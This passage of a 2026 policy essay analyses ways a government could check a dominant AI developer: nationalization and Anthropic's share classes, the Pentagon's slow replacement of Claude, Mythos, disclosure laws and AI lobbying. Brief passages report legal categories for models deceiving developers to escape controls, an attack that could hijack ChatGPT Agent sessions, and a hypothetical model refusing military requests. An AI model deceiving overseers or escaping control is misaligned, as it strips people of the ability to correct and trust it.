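The companies would have to create new shares to pay the tax. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue 100 more and hand them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government's directors would have to pursue the commission's goals even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

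Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in all, several times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. The tax would apply to any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and it would cover data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. Because the bill calls the payment a tax, the government would owe the shareholders nothing. The shareholders would probably argue in court that it was a taking of property. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

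President Trump had endorsed part of the idea two weeks earlier. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials. By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

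A small voluntary stake in an AI company might make the government a more lenient regulator, because the government would profit when the share price rose, and a strict safety order or an antitrust suit could lower that price. Altman's interest in such a stake is therefore no evidence that it would restrain OpenAI.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argued that frontier models cost too much, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. They proposed that if investors gave up on the two companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their computing operations like public water or electricity utilities. Investors did not give up on Anthropic, whose initial public offering in November raised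 more money than any before it. The plan could still be useful after a crash, but a company that is failing in the market is unlikely to be the dominant one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version of public ownership. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, so developers would compete for political favour instead of customers. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and fares and came to protect the existing airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to all companies.

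His argument is strongest where several developers compete closely, as they did in 2026, because the government would be interfering with a working market. If one developer were too far ahead to catch, there would be little competition left to protect. The American Action Forum raises a more specific problem with Sanders's bill, which would put government directors with the same goals on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids them to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce that.

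### Why shares need not bring control

A government could own most of a developer's stock and still be unable to direct it. Anthropic's filing to go public, of 26 October 2026, creates five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. These are the four that matter most here:

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Economic value |
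|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

If the government bought every Class A and Class N share, it would be entitled to all the profits but would lose any vote on which the founders agreed. Issuing more stock would not help, because new shares cannot dilute the founders' Class F shares. The founders' vote ends only after their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on a question, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a government that owned all of Class A would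 win.

The trust would be a second obstacle, since its trustees choose most of the directors and its power has no end date. But the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Sanders's bill would deal with this structure better than buying shares on the stock exchange would. Its tax applies to every class of shares and overrides company rules on issuing them. Taken literally, the bill would require Anthropic to create a second Class F share and a second Class T share for the government. Neither side could then outvote the other, so the commission could block the founders' decisions but not impose its own.

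A government can also gain control through a very small holding if it carries the right powers. The U.S. government's stake in Intel is large but mostly passive, while its single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used the golden share to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto new training runs or the transfer of model weights abroad.

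### What compensation would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which courts usually set at the property's market value on the day of the taking. Owners generally cannot stop a taking that Congress has authorized, but they can sue for compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably owe compensation for a developer's weights and unpublished methods even if it only copied them.

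Anthropic had a market price from 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Trading opened at $111.50 and briefly pushed the valuation above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) gives a lower figure of $1.3 trillion. The difference between the offer price and the opening price alone would change the compensation for nationalizing the company by about $500 billion.

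OpenAI was still private, with a latest target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On these figures, buying both companies would cost about $2.75 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $110 billion a year in interest. It would receive the companies' profits, but only while it kept their products competitive.

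The government would also take on Anthropic's financial commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The share price already reflects these commitments, so they do not add to the compensation. But the government would have to make the payments when they fell due or give up the data centres.

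Compensation would be much lower after a collapse. The government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG in its 2008 rescue, and a shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge found that the government had exceeded its authority but awarded nothing, because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later threw out the claim.

### Running a seized developer

A takeover gains the state little if the company's research stops. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory for several years, imagines such a takeover. The government first forces a developer to supply its current model, which competitors surpass within a few months. It then demands the newest one, but this model refuses some military requests because of how the company trained it.

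The government next compels the company to train those refusals out. Staff do the work, but it takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors start to worry about seizure, so the company struggles to raise money for its computing contracts. The government guarantees the contracts in exchange for seats on the board, and new clearance rules divide the staff. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

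Events in 2026 support only part of jhallard's scenario. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion in November despite the two orders against it, so conflict with the government was not enough to drive investors away. However, neither order made researchers build something they objected to, which is what starts the departures in the scenario.

A government that went further would need a copy of the weights, the software that runs them, the training data, records of past experiments, and the passwords and encryption keys for all of these. Willing engineers could hand everything over quickly. If the company resisted, officials would have to secure every copy at the same time, including those on cloud providers' servers, before anyone could move or delete them.

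A government that took over Anthropic would rent much of its computing power from cloud companies, some of which make competing models. The government could use priority contracts to keep its place in the queue for chips, but new orders take months or years to arrive. Existing data centres are quicker to reassign, and jhallard thinks this could take weeks if the new operator knew how to use them.

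Security would be hardest to maintain just after the takeover, when unfamiliar officials were gaining access and unhappy employees still had it. The government could require security clearances, but these are normally open only to US citizens, and jhallard notes that many people at frontier laboratories are on visas or hold dual citizenship. A strict rule could therefore exclude some of the researchers who best understand the models.

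No US law could force a nationalized developer's staff to stay, since the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. Many of the best researchers are already rich, and a competitor would hire them at once. High pay might not be enough to replace them. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, in jhallard's account, still did not catch up with the leading laboratories. Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to pay civil-service salaries, which are capped at just under $200,000 on the general federal scale, and accept that some employees would leave.

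Staff will have less power to resist nationalization if AI takes over more of the research. According to jhallard, a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is fragile, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would be much easier to control, because governments know how to put pressure on executives. On this view, a government that waited might one day be able to take over a developer without ruining it. But the same automation could give the developer an ever-growing lead, making it more powerful while the government waited.

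### How Britain took power back from the East India Company

The East India Company is the most complete historical example of a state recovering power from a company. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. By the nineteenth century it had a private army and its own system of government (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*).

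Parliament took 101 years to get from the first major law regulating the company to its dissolution:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million and, in the Regulating Act, named a governor-general and council for Bengal |
| 1784 | Set up a government board that could overrule the company's political and military decisions |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except for tea |
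| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, leaving it to govern India on Britain's behalf |
| 1853 | Let the government appoint some of its directors |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and armed forces to the Crown, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 |
| 1874 | Dissolved it on 1 June, under an act of the previous year |

Parliament got its first opportunity when a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London left the company unable to pay its debts. The company needed a loan and had to accept regulation along with it. It resisted more effectively when it was solvent. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to hand the company's powers to seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company denounced this as an attack on its chartered rights, and dozens of members of Parliament had worked for it or owned its stock.

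Fox's bill passed the House of Commons easily. King George III, who disliked Fox, then let it be known that he would consider any lord who voted for it an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it by 95 votes to 76. The king dismissed the government the next day. Company interests backed Fox's rival, William Pitt, whose law of 1784 let the company keep its trade and the right to appoint most of its officials.

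In 1858 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of the company's senior officials, drafted its final defence, a petition against its abolition. Parliament took over India anyway, but treated the shareholders generously. Since 1833 they had received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid from Indian taxes, and in 1874 they got £200 for every £100 of stock. Many of the company's European troops, however, objected to being transferred to the Crown without a new enlistment bonus, and about 10,000 left.

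The comparison with AI has several weaknesses. From 1793 the company's charter ran for twenty years at a time, so Parliament could regularly change the terms, whereas an AI developer needs no charter renewal. The company also relied on the British navy and British loans. Its main assets were land, soldiers and tax offices, which would outlast decades of argument, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. If a developer's lead were growing quickly, a legislature would not have a century to learn how to regulate it.

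### Moving power to the state

In 1858 the British Crown took over the East India Company's rule of India, replacing one unelected ruler with another. Nationalizing an AI developer could likewise end the company's dominance without making power less concentrated, because the government would add the most capable AI to the army, police and tax system it already controlled. Forethought considers a government more likely than a private company to gain a decisive strategic advantage, partly because of that existing power.

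Thierer is particularly worried about speech. He thinks officials with influence over AI companies would press them to change their models' answers, and he compares this to the Federal Communications Commission's recent threats to revoke broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. He also quotes a warning from Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization, that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected to public ownership on similar grounds.

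A government answers to voters and courts in ways that a company does not. According to Anthropic's filing, public investors will generally be unable to affect any vote, while citizens can replace a government at the next election. But that advantage lasts only while elections remain fair, and an official with sole command of a nationalized AI could use it against opponents. Sanders's commissioners would be harder for a president to control than an agency whose head he could dismiss at will, because they would need Senate confirmation and Congress would supply the list of candidates.

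Lawmakers could also limit how much they nationalized and for how long. If they took over one developer and left its competitors private, customers and critics of the government could use a competitor's AI instead. Lawmakers could set an end date, as Congress did in 1918 when it required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The owners got their tracks and trains back in 1920. An AI developer's owners could get their company back too, but the government might keep a copy of the weights.

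## Government dependence on the developer's AI

A government may have the legal power to split, seize or shut down an AI developer and still be unable to use that power. Its agencies may rely on the developer's AI so heavily that an interruption would hurt the government more than the developer. The government may also know too little about the developer's newest models to see that it has a reason to act.

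### How dependence builds up

An agency usually begins with a small trial that it could easily end. If the trial goes well, engineers connect the model to the agency's databases, build automated tasks around it, and adjust their instructions until that model gives reliable results. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the agency would have to retest everything if it switched.

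Staff then learn which questions the model handles badly, and they get out of practice at the tasks it does for them. The agency saves money by shutting down the older software and not replacing analysts who retire. After that, it can't return to the old method just by ordering staff to use it. It can still switch to another AI supplier, but only if a competitor's model is good enough and has approval to run on the agency's networks.

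By February 2026, the US military was partly dependent on Anthropic's AI. Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The Pentagon had other capable suppliers, as OpenAI, Google and xAI had $200 million contracts like Anthropic's. A defence official explained that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the military's shared cloud system. The Pentagon did not know how dependent it had become, and was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude while its leaders threatened to ban it.

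### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military would need at least three months, and perhaps a year or more, to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude for the military, said that installing a different model was simple but replacing everything people had built around Claude was slow.

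The military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for intelligence analysis and targeting. The system contained instructions and workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it if the Pentagon dropped Claude, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The head of one government contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

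Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the switch away from Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. To carry out the ban, Hegseth had to rely on people who preferred Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about errors during the switch, since people used to Claude's typical mistakes might miss a new model's different ones.

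OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). CEPA's *Setting AI Rules of Engagement* notes that Google later joined OpenAI and xAI in allowing classified use of its models. Moving the work took much longer than signing the contracts. In June the Pentagon was still testing the three companies' models, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

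The Pentagon had given its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to stop using Anthropic's products, but it confirmed only on 5 October that they had stopped. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Former military staff and contractors told the BBC that people had still been using Claude for data analysis the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026).

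Hegseth's February announcement said that Anthropic would continue providing its services to the department, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The Pentagon therefore depended during the transition on a company it called a security risk. Anthropic could not switch off the copies already installed, but it could have made the transition harder by refusing to help with faults.

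Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact. He said the military now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application builders could choose among them (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to present the change as a success, since Palantir sells the platform and Michael had led the case against Anthropic.

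Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is weak evidence that the replacements were worse, because the official blamed the military's general AI platform, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

The Pentagon replaced a leading developer, although it took seven months. It had three strong competitors to choose from and had not yet given Claude much independence. Kahn described the military's use as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent that acts alone. If an AI had been ordering spare parts and scheduling repairs across the armed forces for several years, removing it would have taken longer, because few people would remember how to do those jobs without it.

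### Why officials kept discussing Mythos

The military found it harder to give up Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon intelligence agency, was using an early version by April 2026. At the same time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Michael himself called Mythos a national security moment and urged the government to strengthen its networks, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos a National Security Moment*.

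Mythos could help attackers or defenders, depending on who found a flaw first. A defender with early access can repair a program before attackers learn of the problem. Refusing to use the model would leave a government with the same flaws in its software. The NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft products, which government offices use widely. Officials therefore had a practical reason to work with Anthropic even while they excluded it from military contracts.

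Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and fix such flaws. The White House stopped a wider rollout, according to Particle.news, so the government had some say over who could use the model. But only Anthropic could supply it, and a government that wanted more searches, or help with an unusual system, had to ask the company.

In early June, federal agencies wanted to use Mythos but had no guidance from the White House on whether they could (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). On 23 June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid the supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, was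 warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defence. When the Commerce Department eased its separate export controls on 26 June, it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again before the public regained access to Fable 5, which suggests that officials considered the defenders' need more urgent.

Even a short loss of access can matter, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If defenders have six months before attackers can download a comparable model, a three-month dispute with the supplier uses up half that time. The dispute does less harm if another company sells an equally good model.

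A government can also reduce this dependence by making its systems easier to defend. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from attackers may take money and attention away from improving infrastructure. A government with fewer experts of its own also has to rely more on the companies that sell the best tools, and the United States had been cutting some of its expertise. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, lost about a third of its workforce, or roughly 1,000 people. The agency planned to fill just over 300 posts.

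### Economic dependence

A government might hesitate to act against a developer even if no agency used its models, because the company pays taxes and finances construction, and its shares make up part of people's savings. California, for instance, gets much of its income tax from a small number of high earners, whose incomes rise and fall with the stock market. The state also regulates the developers that employ many of them, so a penalty that sharply lowered a developer's share price could reduce the state's revenue.

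The effect on investment could be larger. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. This figure exaggerates the country's dependence on AI, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and many of the chips come from abroad. But no president wants data-centre construction to stop suddenly before an election. If a government order cut off Anthropic's income, the owners of the data centres it leases might also struggle to repay their loans.

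A 30% fall from Anthropic's offer price would cost its shareholders $450 billion. The founders, staff and early investors would bear much of that loss at first. As pension and index funds buy more of the stock, more of the loss would fall on voters who never decided to invest in AI, and some of them would blame the government.

Governments have faced a similar problem with banks they considered too big to fail, meaning that a collapse would damage other banks and businesses so badly that the state would feel forced to prevent it. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and protected all its depositors, including those whose deposits exceeded the insurance limit.

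The same fear has discouraged prosecution. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money through it. It paid $1.9 billion, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if it reformed. In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that criminal charges might harm the national or even the world economy. Prosecutors were more afraid to charge HSBC than a small bank, though they had the same legal power over both.

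Later cases suggest that careful preparation could have reduced this fear. Prosecutors discussed with regulators how Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas could keep operating before both banks pleaded guilty to US crimes in 2014, and no financial crisis followed.

An AI developer is less fragile than a bank in one respect. A bank can collapse in days if its depositors all demand their money, and its losses can spread to the banks that lent to it. A developer has no depositors, and its data centres and model weights still work if its shares become worthless. Replacing a developer's owners could therefore do much less harm than stopping its service. The harm from an order limiting training would be in between, because customers could keep the current model while investors lost some of the profits they expected from the next one.

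Bank regulators also have tools that AI regulators lack. Large US banks must write plans for their own orderly failure, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can close a failed bank on a Friday and reopen it under new management on Monday. A government could require a similar plan from a dominant developer. For example, a trustee could hold a copy of the model's weights while a second company practised running them. This would keep the existing model available during a dispute, but thieves could target the extra copy, and the second company might be unable to develop a successor.

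Customers of a failed bank can usually open an account elsewhere. If one AI developer were far ahead, its customers could not buy the same capability from anyone else, so a plan for keeping its models in service would matter more than a similar plan does for a bank.

### What a government can see inside a developer

Outsiders can test a model that a developer sells, but they may not know about one that it uses only for its own research. Electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that developers may not always disclose what their internal models can do, which would leave the government unsure how capable the most advanced models are.

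California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials some information about the risks of AI that developers use internally. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But they need not publish a report on a particular model until they make it available to outsiders. A company that used a new model privately for six months might therefore send the state only two summaries of its own risk assessments in that time.

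Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, or about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

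Officials learn about failures from incident reports, but a developer can become dominant without any failure. If a new model doubled the speed of a company's research and behaved as intended, the company might have no incident to report. It might mention the change in its risk summaries, but officials would depend on the company's own judgment of how serious the change was.

Developers also have legitimate secrets to protect, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment illustrate. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law under which each developer would write its own safety report and decide what to remove from the public version. An outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers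 also give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy. Officials could then check what the public version left out, and competitors would learn nothing unless the copy leaked.

Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a quarterly survey of developers' most capable models, including those used internally. The president could order it without a new law, under the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, and keep the answers confidential. Quarterly surveys might still be too infrequent during rapid progress. At twice the earlier pace, the length of task that a model could complete would more than double between surveys. Officials would also need enough expertise to notice incomplete or misleading answers.

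### Whether government testers can keep up

Much of that expertise would have to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for advanced AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and works with developers largely through voluntary agreements. Its staff can do useful work when they have access. In 2025 they found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the AI itself, which could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

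Khan argues that the government's advantages are classified intelligence, secure computers, and experts on cyberattacks and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But it lacks its own access to frontier models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent. Even the developers have no agreed way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, or how close a system is to escaping human control. CAISI would have to develop these measurements, probably with help from the companies it was testing.

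The government has also had trouble hiring technical staff. Its Tech Force programme aimed to recruit 1,000 technologists but had brought in only 10 by May 2026, according to Nextgov. This suggests that a larger budget from Congress might not quickly give CAISI a larger team, although the programme serves the whole government and the figure does not measure how many people CAISI has or needs.

OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If five developers each released a model every two months, they would release 30 models a year. A team that needed a month to test each model could evaluate only 12 a year, so CAISI would need three teams to keep up, and five if the developers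 released models twice as often.

A deadline protects companies from an agency that delays their products for months because it is short of staff. Anthropic proposed a stricter system in June, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. This would give officials more power, but an agency without enough testers would still have to choose between stopping a model it did not understand and letting it through.

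Under either arrangement, officials would not learn in time about a model that a developer kept for itself if testing began only when the developer prepared a model for release. They would need a separate right to inspect internal models, triggered by, for example, the use of a certain amount of compute or the start of large-scale automated research.

### When several suppliers are enough

In September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. He said the military should have several suppliers because the best one could change every month. His argument is also the best reply to the worry about dependence. A government that drops a supplier bears the cost of switching and, if the new model is worse, has to work with lower quality for as long as the gap lasts. If several developers are nearly equal, that loss in quality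 is small.

Having several suppliers can also make switching easier, but only if the agency has already installed and approved their models. In February the Pentagon had contracts with four frontier developers, but only one of them had a frontier model on its classified networks. By autumn it had moved its classified work to several suppliers, so it could probably replace any one of them in less than seven months.

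This protection fails if one developer gets far enough ahead. If progress speeds up, that can happen even while the second-best developer stays the same number of months behind. A government that cut off the leader would have to work with a much weaker model until someone caught up, which might never happen if the lead was growing. In cyber defence, a smaller gap might cause trouble, because the second-best model could miss a flaw that an attacker found with the best one.

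Having several suppliers also gives a government little protection if they all depend on the same cloud company or all refuse the same request. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, but after protests by the public and its own staff it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. The suppliers' financial risks may not be independent either, because all their share prices could fall if investors thought the government would treat every developer as it had treated one.

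A second supplier is most useful if it already does some of the agency's real work, so that staff know its faults before they need it in an emergency. This means paying for two systems and giving the weaker one some jobs that the stronger one could do better. An agency under pressure to save money may cancel the second contract, especially if the leading supplier has been reliable for years.

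## Political influence over the decision to act

A government that could replace a developer's services, and knows what the developer is doing, still has to decide to act. Politicians and officials make that decision, and a dominant developer has the money and the motive to influence them.

### How market power becomes political power

A firm can use money to gain political power, then use that power to make more money. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence.

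The circle starts with a competitive advantage, which is often temporary. If the firm turns it into lasting market power, it also becomes better at influencing politics. Since bribes are illegal, one common method is to let officials expect a well-paid job later, and officials value that prospect more if the firm is sure to survive. At the height of the 2008 financial crisis, JPMorgan Chase could credibly offer such a future job, but Citigroup could not. A concentrated industry also has fewer companies lobbying against each other, and its specialists have fewer other employers to choose from.

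Market power also gives the firm more to lose. Voters may turn against a monopolist, or other interest groups may want a share of its profits. Zingales thinks a state can most easily take over a business that owes its position to being first, because the economy loses little when someone else runs it. By this reasoning, a developer whose AI did most of the research would have more reason to fear a takeover than one that relied on its staff.

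The firm then uses its influence to block competitors or avoid enforcement, which increases its market power and starts the circle again.

Companies spend surprisingly little on political influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that companies don't need to spend more because the public is too disorganized to put up much opposition and officials avoid offending a possible future employer even without being paid. He therefore recommends judging corporate power by what companies get, not by what they spend. His examples include the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop an antitrust case against Google, although its staff had concluded that the company broke the law. People from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. Zingales asks what role the visits played,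 but he has no evidence that they changed the decision. He also cites a finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, although those banks may have differed from others in ways that explain part of the gap.

The East India Company spent two centuries using its wealth to gain political power and its power to gain more wealth, but a determined legislature can break this cycle. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914, and forced banks and utility companies to split up in the 1930s. Zingales thinks whether the cycle continues depends largely on the media, campaign-finance rules, the independence of courts and prosecutors, and how the public feels about big business.

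AI developers may not yet have enough market power for the first step. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. For use of frontier models, the index is about 1,150, below the 1,800 at which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. But the result depends on how the market is defined. If three developers have 88% of businesses' use through programming interfaces, that market scores at least 2,580.

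### Lobbying and elections in 2026

Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's spending, for example, comes to about $7 million a year, or 0.01% of its annual recurring revenue.

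Much more money went into the November congressional elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Many of these groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

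Two rival networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and in February his company announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, which may not spend the money on elections. Although the two networks attack each other, both support some guardrails, including protection for children online.

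| Race | Spending by the two networks and their allies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District (Democratic primary) | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future; about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Graham lost |
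| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint from Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts from Public First | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future had a clear reason to oppose Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. His defeat is poor evidence that the group's money worked, because Public First spent almost twice as much on his side and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

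Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's political spending, thinks the super PACs were mainly trying to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). A politician might avoid the subject of AI for fear of an $8 million campaign against them, and election results would not show that influence.

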